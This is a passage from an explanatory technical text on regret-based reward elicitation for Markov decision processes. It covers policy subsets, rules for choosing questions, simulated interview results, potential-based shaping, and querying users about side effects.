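The planner needs only some of these policies for a single calculation. Each parameter in these tests had its own interval, so a reward of dimension 8 had at most 2⁸ = 256 corners, and the optimal policies at those corners would have been enough to compute the minimax regret exactly. But the planner can reuse the full set after any further answers, because it contains an optimal policy for every feasible reward. If the planner kept only the corner policies, it would have to solve new MDPs whenever an answer created new corners.

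### Keeping only some of the policies

A planner can save time by keeping a subset of the nondominated policies. Let ε be the most that this costs under any feasible reward, that is, the largest gap between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best policy in the subset. If the adversary can choose only rivals from the subset, Regan and Boutilier prove two bounds:

- The computed minimax regret is at most ε below the true minimax regret.
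- The max regret of the policy that the planner chooses is at most 2ε above the true minimax regret.

The computed figure may be too low but never too high, because the adversary has fewer rivals to choose from. The error is at most ε because, under any reward, the missing rivals can beat the best rival in the subset by no more than ε. For the same reason, the chosen policy's max regret is at most the computed figure plus ε. The computed figure never exceeds the true minimax regret, so the second bound tightens from 2ε to ε when only the adversary's choices are restricted.

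For example, suppose the delivery robot's planner keeps only Quiet. The best policy can beat Quiet by up to 4, at q = 0, so ε is 4. Because the adversary can compare the planner's choice only with Quiet, the planner chooses Quiet and computes a regret of 0. The true minimax regret is 2.86 and Quiet's true max regret is 4, both within the bounds. A planner that reported a regret of 0 without adding ε would wrongly present Quiet as optimal.

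A small subset of the policies can give a very accurate estimate of minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier ran πWitness on random problems with three additive terms, giving priority to changes in the policies that had improved the collection most. With 256 states, the error in minimax regret fell below 2 percent after 500 policies, which took under two hours to find. Computing minimax regret with these policies then took less than 0.4 seconds. The system can therefore find the policies before the user's session starts and compute minimax regret between questions.

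However, πWitness does not supply the value of ε, so if it is stopped early, the possible size of the error is unknown. In *Robust Online Optimization*, Regan and Boutilier solved this problem with the *nondominated region vertex* algorithm. It divides the feasible set into regions, one for each policy in the subset, where that policy is the best of the subset. Within a region, the error is largest at a corner, so the algorithm checks only corners. It adds the best policy for the corner with the largest error to the subset, redraws the regions, and repeats until the error at every corner is below a chosen threshold.

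With the delivery robot, the algorithm might start at q = 0 and find Fast. Fast's region is at first the whole feasible set, and its largest error is 10, at q = 2. Adding Quiet splits the set at q = 4/7, where the two policies are equally good. Each is also optimal at its own end of the set, so the error is zero everywhere and the algorithm stops. On random problems with 128 states, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1 percent of its initial value, and 2,000 policies reduced it to almost 0.1 percent.

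The best subset also changes during elicitation. Once the user says that q is at least 1, Fast is no longer optimal for any feasible reward, so the planner can discard it and use the space for another policy. In the handwashing model, Regan and Boutilier kept less than 5 percent of the nondominated policies, few enough to compute minimax regret within one second. They assumed the system had ten seconds to update the subset while the caregiver answered each question.

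With a fixed subset of policies, the upper bound on max regret stopped improving after about 40 questions, at roughly 18 percent of its initial value. More answers could not reduce it further because the rest was due to policies missing from the subset. When the subset was updated, the bound fell to 20 percent of its initial value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed subset, and eventually reached zero.

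### Algorithms for additive rewards and later work

These methods accept any reward with linear constraints. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions*, Regan and Boutilier developed exact and approximate algorithms specifically for additive rewards.

Additivity simplifies the programs above in a direct way. If fᵢ(v) and gᵢ(v) are the component occupancies of the planner's policy and its rival, each constraint in the master program becomes

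δ ≥ Σᵢ Σᵥ rᵢ(v)·[gᵢ(v) − fᵢ(v)]

The planner needs to store only the rival's component occupancies, and the adversary chooses only the contributions rᵢ(v). But the master program still has an occupancy variable for every state-action pair, and the mixed-integer subproblem has a binary variable for each pair, so a very large state space remains a problem even when the reward has few parameters.

Later researchers looked for ways to share the computation between users. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, describe each policy by a vector of totals, one for each unknown weight. In their example, a holidaymaker chooses between sporty or artistic activities, so each policy has a sporting total and an artistic total. These totals depend only on the dynamics and on which activities count as sporty or artistic, so the system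 can compute a set of good policies once and use it for people with different tastes.

The algorithm builds this set by calculating how each change of action in a single state would alter the totals. It groups the changes that alter the totals in similar directions and makes all the changes in a group together, which produces fewer but more distinct policies than trying every change separately. It then keeps only policies that could be optimal for some weights and that differ from the others by more than a chosen tolerance.

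When a user arrives, the system compares the policies in pairs, starting with the check that takes the least computation. It first checks whether one policy is at least as good as the other on every total, as Quiet is against Slow. If not, it uses a linear program to check whether one policy is better under all the weights that remain possible, as Quiet is against Fast once q is at least 1. The system asks the user only if both checks fail. Weng and Zanuttini's algorithm also asks the user only when necessary, but does so while it is still constructing the policy.

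Benavent and Zanuttini extended the mixed-integer subproblem to accept advice about actions. For example, a caregiver watching the system might say that waiting is the right action in state s. The planner can then add the constraint I(s, wait) = 1 to the subproblem, which restricts the adversary to rewards that make waiting optimal in s. The rewards that agree with the advice may no longer form a polytope, but the program can still handle them because it has 0-or-1 variables. The caregiver does not have to give any numbers, but must know which action is best once long-term effects are included.

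## Choosing the next question, and how many are needed

After each computation of minimax regret, the system stops if the max regret of its policy is no higher than the designer's preset tolerance τ. Otherwise it selects and asks a question, uses the inequality implied by the answer to constrain the feasible reward set, and computes minimax regret again. The choice of question matters because even a truthful answer can leave the same uncertainty about which policy to follow.

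### Two rules for bound queries

For a bound query, the system has to choose both a reward and the number b to compare it with. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* gives two simple rules for this. Both start from the *gap* of each state and action, which is the width of the range in which its reward may still lie:

Δ(s,a) = max r(s,a) − min r(s,a), over all feasible rewards r

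Under *halve the largest gap*, the system asks about the pair with the largest gap and sets b at its midpoint, so either answer halves the gap. This suits a designer who wants to know the reward function for its own sake. With 50 equal gaps, the first 50 questions halve each gap once, including the gaps for states that no sensible policy would enter.

Under *current solution*, the system also uses the two policies that the planner has just computed. Let f be the occupancies of the policy that minimises max regret, and g the occupancies of the adversary's policy. The system asks about the pair with the highest score

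max{ f(s,a)·Δ(s,a), g(s,a)·Δ(s,a) }

and again sets b at the midpoint. The product f(s,a)·Δ(s,a) is the most that the value of policy f can vary because of this one reward. If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, the score is zero and the system does not ask.

In *Robust Online Optimization*, Regan and Boutilier used a shorter version that weights each gap by f alone. This can score a reward too low when only the adversary's policy earns much of it. For example, suppose a robot can take a route worth exactly 5 or a route worth anything from 0 to 6. To minimise max regret, the planner takes the uncertain route with probability 1/6. The uncertain reward then scores 1 under the shorter version, but 6 under the full version if the adversary's policy takes that route.

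### Scoring components instead of states

When the reward is additive, the system can score each component's contribution rᵢ(x) instead of each state and action. The score becomes

max{ fᵢ(x), gᵢ(x) }·Δᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) and gᵢ(x) are the component occupancies and Δᵢ(x) is the gap of the contribution. Halve the largest gap needs only the second factor.

Adding up the occupancies can change which question comes first. Suppose a policy in the handwashing task gives spoken reminders at all 14 steps, with an occupancy of 0.5 at each, and calls the caregiver in only one state, with an occupancy of 1. If all the gaps are equal, the call scores twice as high as any single reminder. But the 14 reminders share one number in an additive reward, so their occupancies add up to 7. Scoring by component therefore puts the reminder first, with seven times the score of the call.

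The designer also has to decide how to ask about a contribution. If the weights add up to 1, a calibration question with component i set to x instead of its best value is enough. The sure outcome is then worth rᵢ(x) and a draw with probability b is worth b, so the person's choice directly answers the bound query. But the person still has to picture all the components at once.

The alternative is to ask about local values and weights separately. Each type of question then needs its own score, which is the most that the policy's value can change as the unknown number moves across its range:

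- for the local value of x: fᵢ(x)·λᵢ·Δvᵢ(x)
- for the weight of component i: [ Σₓ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ(x) ]·Δλᵢ

The system can compute the same scores for the adversary's policy, using the highest feasible estimate for any λᵢ or vᵢ it doesn't know. Suppose the weight of tidiness lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and a half-tidy lab has a local value between 0.2 and 0.8. The lab was half tidy for 3 discounted steps and fully tidy for 6 under "tidying first". The local value scores 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08, and the weight scores (6 + 3 × 0.8) × 0.3 = 2.52. The weight question therefore comes first, although it is harder for the person to answer. A designer could divide each score by the estimated effort of answering.

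Both kinds of question involve gambles the person could face, so they are decision-theoretically sound. Regan and Boutilier describe their own heuristics for additive rewards in the same way.

### The delivery robot

The delivery robot in the previous section had two unknown weights, q for quiet and b for the battery, each between 0 and 2. Fast was worth 9 + 2q + 5b and Quiet was worth 5 + 9q + 5b, so Quiet was better when q was above 4/7. Suppose the user's true weights are q = 0.7 and b = 1.2. In each round, the adversary can do equally well with Fast or Quiet, and the scores below use Quiet. Under the current solution strategy, the interview goes as follows.

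| Question | Score of quiet | Score of battery | Answer | Minimax regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is q at least 1? | 9 × 2 = 18 | 5 × 2 = 10 | No | 1.71 |
| Is b at least 1? | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Yes | 1.71 |
| Is q at least 0.5? | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Yes | 0.43 |
| Is b at least 1.5? | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | No | 0.43 |
| Is q at least 0.75? | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | No | 0.36 |
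| Is b at least 1.25? | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | No | 0.36 |
| Is q at least 0.625? | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | Yes | 0 |

The system is right to ask about quiet first. But each time it halves the range of q, the battery has the higher score, so it uses three of its seven questions on the battery's weight, which cannot affect the decision. The "halve the largest gap" rule does about as well here. It alternates between the two weights and needs seven or eight questions, depending on which it asks about first.

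The battery scores highly because it contributes a lot to the value of both policies. Regret, however, depends on the difference between their values, in which each contribution is multiplied by gᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x). A better score would therefore be

|gᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)|·Δᵢ(x)

Both policies spend 5 discounted steps with the battery charged, so the battery's score is zero in every round. The system then asks only the four questions about q.

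This rule always yields a question while any regret remains. If every uncertain contribution had a score of zero, the adversary's policy would beat the planner's by the same amount under every feasible reward. The planner could then reduce its max regret by switching to the adversary's policy, which is impossible if its own policy already minimises max regret. However, the rule compares the planner's policy with only one rival at a time, so it may miss a component that matters against a different rival until the adversary chooses that rival.

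Tolerating some loss also shortens the interview. If the user can accept a loss of up to 0.5, the system can stop once it knows q is between 0.5 and 1. That takes three questions under the current solution strategy and two if the score uses the difference between the policies.

### What simulated interviews found

Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* first compared the two rules on 20 randomly generated MDPs with 50 uncertain rewards. A program took the user's place and answered the questions from the true reward. The current solution rule reduced max regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average and left 67.8 percent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards. The halve the largest gap rule left only 15.6 percent. It therefore revealed far more about the reward function, but the planner did not need most of that information to choose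 a policy.

Regan's slides for a research proposal, also titled *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, add that the current solution rule needed half as many questions as the other rule to eliminate regret. This advantage is much larger than in the delivery robot example. One likely reason is that the random problems had a separate reward for each state and action, and a policy may rarely enter many of those states. Weighting by occupancy filters these out well, but it helps less with two or three components, since every policy spends all its time at some value of each one.

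The planning criterion also affects how quickly questions help. Regan and Boutilier report that minimax regret guided elicitation much more effectively than maximin.

In the server allocation problem, the current solution strategy brought regret close to zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered only 108 of the 900 entries in the reward table (12 percent), with slightly fewer than two questions on average for each entry covered.

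In these questions, the system treated the entries separately, although the reward for two servers is the sum of their individual rewards. If it had asked about server 1 alone with two units under high demand, the answer would have applied to every state where this is true of server 1. Server 2 can then have zero or one unit and any of three levels of demand, so the answer would have covered 6 states, or 60 state-action pairs. If the question had been about server 1 with no units instead, the answer would have covered 120 pairs.

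The handwashing task had 12 reward parameters. Regan and Boutilier picked the true rewards at random and placed an interval of random width around each, so the initial bounds always included the true values. The system chose its questions using the version of the current solution strategy that uses only f. Each question was still about the reward for one state and action, which in this model is a sum of four terms. A yes therefore meant that the sum was at least b, but it didn't determine how much each term contributed.

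When the system kept updating its set of nondominated policies, the first 12 or so questions removed four-fifths of the initial bound on max regret, and removing the rest took about 48 more.

The three tests compare as follows:

| Test | Uncertain rewards | Questions | Questions per uncertain reward | Regret at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Fewer than 100 on average | Fewer than 2 | Zero |
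| Server allocation | 900 | 200 | 0.22 | Near zero |
| Handwashing | 12 | About 60 | 5 | Zero |

The test with the fewest parameters needed the most questions per parameter. The problems differ in other ways, but this pattern is to be expected. Most entries in a table of 900 separate entries matter so little that the system can skip them. But when 12 numbers determine the rewards in thousands of situations, each number affects many decisions and may have to be known more precisely. Additivity should therefore reduce the number of questions by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of parameters.

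The figure of 60 is also less impressive given that five bound queries about each of the 12 parameters would narrow every interval to 1/32 of its original width, or about 3 percent, without any clever selection. The gain is clearer in the early questions, since 12 answers removed most of the possible loss. Without an additive reward, even one question for each of the 3,012 state-action pairs would have been impractical.

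Any selection rule needs a minimum number of questions to guarantee finding the best policy, because k yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2ᵏ different results, and every policy that might be best must be among them. The random problems with a reward dimension of 8 had 6,116 nondominated policies on average. If each of 6,116 policies is the only best one for some feasible reward, no rule can guarantee finding the best policy in fewer than 13 questions, because 2¹² is 4,096. If the designer accepts a small loss, the system has to distinguish between fewer policies, so the minimum falls.

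The tests used simulated answers without errors, so real people would probably need to answer more questions. The tests also did not measure how long each question takes to answer. A caregiver might need a minute or more to think through a single gamble, in which case 60 questions would take at least an hour. The server problem had no user, which Regan's proposal lists as a drawback because it makes the wording of questions irrelevant. The proposal suggests other applications instead, including advising travellers on when to buy a flight and scheduling CT scans in hospitals. Each traveller or hospital would have its own reward, so the number of questions would matter for every new user.

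The models were also small. The same proposal describes the exact mixed-integer method for computing regret as effective for fewer than ten states. Its faster approximations had low error in tests but no guarantee.

### The value of a question

Current solution estimates which unknown reward contributes most to the value of a policy. A more direct approach is to calculate how much an answer would reduce regret. For a possible question φ, let R(φ,ρ) be the feasible reward set after the answer ρ. Regan's proposal defines the *expected value of information* of φ as

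MMR(R) − Σ Pr(ρ | φ)·MMR(R(φ,ρ)), summed over the possible answers

This definition needs a prior to supply the probabilities of the answers. Without one, the proposal uses the reduction that φ achieves under its least helpful answer:

min over ρ of [ MMR(R) − MMR(R(φ,ρ)) ]

For the delivery robot at the start of the interview, with all values of q and b from 0 to 2 equally likely, four possible questions compare as follows:

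| Question | Regret after yes | Regret after no | Guaranteed reduction | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is b at least 1? | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Is q at least 1? | 0 | 1.71 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Is q at least 0.5? | 0.48 | 0 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| Is q at least 4/7? | 0 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Both measures correctly give the battery question no value. They also show that the midpoint is a poor place to ask about q. If the interview had asked about q at 4/7, where Fast and Quiet are equally good, it would have needed no other questions.

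Regan's proposal also mentions *volumetric* rules, which choose questions that divide the feasible set into parts of equal size. The robot's feasible set is a square, and the questions at q = 1 and b = 1 each cut it in half. A volumetric rule would therefore rate them equally, even though only one is useful.

The designer can ask at the point where the best policy changes by presenting the difference between two policies as a trade-off. Compared with Quiet, Fast gives 4 more punctual steps and 7 fewer quiet ones, with the same number of charged steps. A user who prefers the 7 quiet steps tells the system that 7q is at least 4. The user doesn't have to consider probabilities or the battery, but does have to judge how much two quantities matter over the whole course of events.

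The proposal suggests similar comparisons of occupancies within one component. For example, one option might leave the lab messy for 4 steps, half tidy for 2 and tidy for 4, and another might leave it messy for 2, half tidy for 6 and tidy for 2. If the local values are 0 for messy, h for half tidy and 1 for tidy, the first option scores 4 + 2h and the second 2 + 6h. Preferring the first means h is at most 0.5. Such a comparison can narrow down local values, but a question has to include at least two components to provide any information about their weights.

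These calculations are much slower than the current solution strategy, which reuses the policies that the planner has already found. For 12 parameters with ten possible thresholds each, there are 120 questions with two answers each, so the system must compute minimax regret 240 times. At one second per computation, the limit that Regan and Boutilier set for the handwashing model, choosing each question would take four minutes. For a table of 900 entries, it would take five hours. A designer could instead use the difference between the policies' occupancies to select three promising parameters and calculate the value of information only for those. That requires 60 computations, or about a minute.

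If the planner maximises expected value instead of minimising max regret, a question is worth the average improvement in the policy it then chooses. With the same prior, the planner starts with Quiet. If the user answers "no" to "is q at least 1?", q averages 0.5 and Fast is better by 0.5. The user says no half the time, so the question is worth 0.25. Asking whether q is at least 1.5 is worth nothing, because the planner would choose Quiet after either answer.

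However, two questions may be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose that the user values quiet separately by day and by night, and that the 7 extra quiet steps under Quiet divide equally between the two. Each weight is 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, independently of the other. Quiet is better on average, and it is still better by 0.2 if only one weight is 0. If both are 0, Fast is better by 4. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time would ask neither. But the chance that both weights are 0 is 0.16, so asking both questions is worth 0.16 × 4 = 0.64.

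A system has to plan whole sequences of questions to avoid this mistake. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* takes this approach, but the possible utility functions and questions both form continuous ranges, so standard POMDP solution methods do not apply. Most practical systems look only one question ahead or use a rule such as current solution.

Work on choosing questions has continued outside the MDP setting. Boutilier's publications from 2025 include *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* and a paper on generating synthetic dialogues for conversational elicitation. In a conversation, a user can volunteer something that no bound query would have covered, such as a particular dislike of noise at night. But a system can't tell from this remark how many late deliveries the user would accept in exchange for a quiet night. To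 use the remark in computing regret, the system would have to translate it into an inequality or ask a follow-up trade-off question.

### Asking questions while planning

In all of these methods, the planner computes a policy first and the system then looks for a useful question. The *interactive value iteration* of Weng and Zanuttini does both at once. Ordinary value iteration starts with a rough estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly updates it:

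V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ·Σ Pr(s′|s,a)·V(s′) ], summed over the possible next states s′

Each update compares the available actions and keeps the best. When the sizes of the rewards are unknown, the planner can instead keep a list of totals for each action, such as the expected discounted number of good, medium and bad rewards that would follow. It then asks the tutor which list is better only if it cannot work this out from the known order of the rewards and the previous answers.

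For example, "good, then medium" is better than "medium, then bad", so no question is needed. The order alone doesn't determine whether "good, then bad" is better than "medium, then medium". With a bad reward of 0, a good reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first sequence is better when a medium reward is below 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Asking the tutor to choose between them is therefore equivalent to a bound query at about 0.53. Halving the range would have put the query at 0.5, and the planner might then have needed another question to decide between the sequences.

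The same approach works for an additive reward, with one total for each value of each component. If the delivery robot had to choose between an action that leads to Fast's totals and one that leads to Quiet's, it would compare (9, 2, 5) with (5, 9, 5). The battery totals cancel out, so the system would ask the user to choose between 4 punctual steps and 7 quiet ones. This question also had the highest value of information, and the system finds it without evaluating any alternatives.

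But value iteration updates every state, including those the robot will hardly ever enter, so some of the tutor's answers may concern decisions that have almost no effect on the total reward. Early updates also cover only the next few steps. The best action over three steps may not be the best over thirty, so the tutor may settle a comparison that later updates make irrelevant. Current solution, by contrast, uses occupancies to avoid unimportant states, but it sets thresholds at midpoints unrelated to the choice between policies.

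A designer can combine the two approaches, because the tutor's answers also define a polytope of possible rewards. The planner could compute minimax regret over this polytope after each answer and stop asking questions once the regret falls below τ, even if some comparisons in rarely visited states remain unresolved.

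## What can safely be left unspecified

When the interview stops, much of the reward function is usually still unknown. Max regret limits what the designer can lose by not asking about the rest. If the true reward r* lies in the feasible reward set, and the planner has the right states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, then the chosen policy π satisfies

max over π′ of V(π′, r*) − V(π, r*) ≤ MR(π)

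The guarantee follows from the definition of max regret, because r* is one of the feasible rewards. For an additive model, the feasible set contains only additive rewards, so the guarantee no longer holds if the person's preferences are not additive.

The guarantee applies to the expected total reward, so a policy with zero max regret can still do badly in an unlucky run. The guarantee also requires the true max regret or an upper bound on it. The relaxed computation in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* gives only a lower bound, so the loss could be 3 even when the computed bound is 0.5.

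What zero max regret guarantees also depends on the starting state. Regan and Boutilier note that if every state has some chance of being the first, a policy with the highest expected value is also best from every state. But if the office robot always starts in the mailroom, the guarantee covers only what can happen from there. If somebody carries the robot to a room it would never have entered, a policy with zero max regret may act badly.

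Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether a designer has enough information. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application, the designer does not need to know which is true. To choose a policy, the designer needs only one that is optimal for every reward function that fits the data.

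### The unit and the zero point

The designer never has to elicit the unit of reward. Rescaling the feasible reward functions by different amounts can change the minimax choice, as it did for the delivery robot, but not which policy is best under the true reward.

In a discounted problem that never ends, the designer can also leave the reward's zero point unspecified, because adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value. This doesn't hold if the task can end early.

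Suppose the handwashing system can prompt immediately, which gives a reward of −2, and the person finishes three steps later. If it waits instead, the person finishes unaided after eight steps. Finishing earns a reward of 10 and ends the session. With a discount factor of 0.9, prompting is worth −2 + 10 × 0.9³ = 5.29 and waiting is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30.

Now suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward of every step in the session. The system receives this bonus four times if it prompts, which is worth 3.44 after discounting, and nine times if it waits, which is worth 6.13. The totals are then 8.73 for prompting and 10.43 for waiting, so the system now lets the person keep struggling.

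In a task that ends, the designer has to find out how another step compares with the session being over. One number is enough for the whole sum, because raising one component's zero point by c and lowering another's by c does not change the total.

### Weights, precision and states not worth reaching

A weight does not affect the choice of policy if all nondominated policies have the same occupancies on its component, as with the delivery robot's battery. This is always true of a component that the machine cannot influence, such as the weather, as long as the reward function has a separate term for that component.

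The condition applies to every policy that is optimal for some weights in the feasible set, including extreme values of the weight in question. If the battery's weight could be very large, a policy that sacrifices punctuality to save power might also be optimal. The designer may therefore need a rough upper limit on a weight before ignoring its exact value.

If the occupancies are nearly equal, ignoring the weight loses little value. Suppose the designer knows all the other contributions, the range for this weight has width w, and the nondominated policies' scores on its component differ by at most d. Planning with any weight in the range then loses at most w·d, because the chosen policy is at least as good as the true best policy under the assumed weight, and correcting the weight changes the difference between their values by at most w·d. If the range has width 0.5 and the scores differ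 by at most 0.2, the loss is at most 0.1.

The reward can be left imprecise wherever the same policy stays optimal. Regan and Boutilier show that the value of the best policy is a piecewise linear function of the reward, with one piece for each nondominated policy. A planner can check whether one piece covers the whole feasible set by looking only at the set's corners, because a policy that is optimal at every corner is also optimal for every mixture of the corners, and therefore for every feasible reward.

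A small error in the boundary between two pieces also causes little loss. The delivery robot should switch from Fast to Quiet when the weight of quiet passes 4/7, or about 0.57. If the true weight is 0.55, following Quiet instead of Fast loses 4 − 7 × 0.55 = 0.15.

The designer needs only an upper limit on the reward for states that the policy never enters. When the planner compares its policy with an alternative policy, it multiplies each reward by the alternative's occupancy minus the current policy's occupancy. If the current policy's occupancy is zero, this difference cannot be negative, so only a high reward can cause regret.

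For example, suppose the office robot earns 1 per step for its normal work and could stand in a storeroom instead. If the user says that a step in the storeroom is no better than a step of normal work, going there gains the robot nothing, whether the storeroom's reward is 0 or −1,000. Conversely, if the policy already collects a reward as often as any other policy could, the designer needs only a lower limit on that reward.

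The exact penalty for a bad state can be left unspecified only if the policy never enters that state, even by accident. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of falling down a stairwell whenever it takes a shortcut. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 100 for the fall justifies a detour that reduces reward by up to 1, and a penalty of 1,000 justifies one that reduces it by up to 10. The designer therefore has to know how bad the fall is.

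Fewer numbers can be skipped in this way when the reward is additive, because each value of a component appears in many states and the policy usually visits at least one of them.

### Potential-based shaping

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of such changes, which researchers call *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, its *potential*, and adds

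γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. These additions cancel along any course of events. The first step adds γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁), which removes the potential of s₁. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the total after T steps as

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves all regrets unchanged.

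In an earlier example, a user assigned a reward of 10 to holding the mail, and the robot stood still with the mail forever. Shaping can reward the same progress harmlessly. Suppose holding the mail has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for picking up the mail, −1 for each further step of holding it, and −10 for handing it over. If the robot delivers the mail on the step after the pickup, the discounted additions total 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. They also total 0 if it holds the mail forever, so it gains nothing by keeping it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not have this form.

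Choosing the zero point is a special case of potential shaping, because a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds c to the reward at every step. But if the task ends, the potential of the final state leaves a remainder in the total reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, which rules out the constant bonus that misled the handwashing system.

Shaping reduces the number of rewards that matter, but it does not necessarily make them easier to elicit. The office robot has 400 states, so the designer can choose 400 potentials. If the transition probabilities are known, some equivalent reward table has a 0 for standing still in every state, which leaves 2,400 of the 2,800 entries to elicit. But those entries would combine what the user wants with what is likely to happen next, which people already find hard to separate.

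Shaping can also make an additive reward non-additive. In the ring of computers, suppose machine 4 has a potential of 1 when it is working and 0 when it has failed. Suppose also that nobody reboots anything and failed machines stay failed. When machine 4 is working, shaping adds an average of 0.9 × 0.95 − 1 = −0.145 if machine 3 is working and 0.9 × 0.475 − 1 ≈ −0.57 if machine 3 has failed. When machine 4 has failed, shaping adds 0. The shaped reward depends on the two machines jointly and fails the coin test, but it leads to the same policies as the original sum.

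Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than shaping or a positive rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look best. But a designer usually knows something about the dynamics. For example, a designer who does not know where all the walls in a building are still knows that a robot can move only to a neighbouring location.

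Jenner and colleagues asked whether this sort of knowledge allows other additions to the reward. They represented the knowledge as a list of possible moves and required that, whenever the machine could move from a state to either of two others, different actions could lead to each. Under this condition, bounded shaping is still the only addition that preserves the best policies for every original reward and all dynamics consistent with the list. The designer can also leave unspecified the rewards of moves that are not on the list, since those moves never happen.

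A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities has much more freedom in choosing the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in one particular MDP. Each state can be given any value Ψ(s), provided that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state averages exactly Ψ(s) for the best actions and less, by any amount, for every other action. But to use this freedom, the designer must first know which actions are best, which is what the questions were meant to establish.

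Shaping makes it harder for the designer to compare two users' rewards, because equivalent rewards can have very different numerical values. Jenner and colleagues solve this by using the member with the smallest weighted sum of squares to represent each family of equivalent rewards.

### New dynamics and new actions

Apart from the unit and potential-based shaping, whether most of these omissions are safe depends on the dynamics. Suppose the office robot succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts to hand over mail. A designer could give 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, 8 for either outcome, or 7.5 for a success and 10 for a failure. All three rewards average 8 per attempt, so they lead to the same behaviour and the designer doesn't need to ask which is right. If a better gripper raises the success rate to 95 percent, the averages become 9.5, 8 and 7.63, so only the first reward gives the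 robot a reason to use it.

A new action can make a weight matter for the first time. The delivery robot's interview narrowed the weight of quiet, q, to between 0.625 and 0.75, and the robot followed Quiet, which was worth 5 + 9q + 5b, where b is the weight of the battery. Suppose the building now installs a charging dock, which allows a policy that is on time for 4 steps, quiet for 8 and charged for 9. This policy is worth 4b − 1 − q more than Quiet.

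The answers to the three battery questions were useless at the time, but they put b between 1 and 1.25, so we now know the robot should use the dock. Without them, b could be anywhere between 0 and 2, and a robot that kept following Quiet could lose up to 6.4. One new question would be enough to settle the choice, because the dock is better whenever b is at least 0.5.

The feasible set remains valid when the dynamics change, as long as the user's preferences stay the same. A designer who keeps the user's answers as well as the policy can recompute max regret under the new dynamics and ask only the questions that have become relevant.

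### False answers

The guarantee also fails if a false answer excludes the true reward. Suppose the weight of quiet is really 0.3, but the delivery robot's user mistakenly says it is at least 1. The planner chooses Quiet and reports a max regret of zero, although the policy loses 4 − 7 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The designer can check how much the policy depends on each answer by deleting the answers one at a time and recomputing the policy's max regret. If at most one answer is false, the true reward satisfies all the others, so the loss is at most the largest max regret found this way. In the original interview, before the dock, the answers about quiet were that q was below 1, at least 0.5, below 0.75 and at least 0.625. Without the last answer, q could be as low as 0.5, where Quiet loses 0.5. Deleting any other single answer leaves Quiet's max regret at zero. One false answer in this interview could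 therefore cause a loss of at most 0.5.

### Components missing from the reward

Leaving a component out of the reward sets its weight to zero, and no regret bound covers the resulting loss. If the missing component has weight λ and a local value between 0 and 1, it can increase the loss by as much as λ/(1 − γ), or 10λ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The user's answers about the other components don't limit λ.

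*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a paper about such omissions, gives the example of a machine that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model attaches no penalty to a dirty rug. More questions about delivery speed would not have helped. The designer needs a way to notice that the rug matters, or at least that the machine's plan will affect it.

### Asking about side effects

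*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) reverses the default. Its machine treats an unmentioned feature as if it had unlimited weight, and must not change it until the user gives permission.

The machine sorts the features of a factored MDP into free features (which it may change), locked features (which it may not) and unknown features. It then looks for the best policy that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. To enforce this in the linear program for the best occupancies, it only has to set the occupancies of the forbidden states to zero.

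In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes and opening a door, and a slower one requires only opening the door. There is also a third box and another door. To find the features worth asking about, the robot's algorithm first plans the best route with every unknown feature free to change. This route dirties the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The algorithm then locks the carpet and plans again, which makes the first box and the door relevant. Locking the first box as well adds the second box. The algorithm continues until it has covered every combination of the relevant features, skipping those whose best route it already knows. No route touches the third box or the other door, so the robot does not ask about them.

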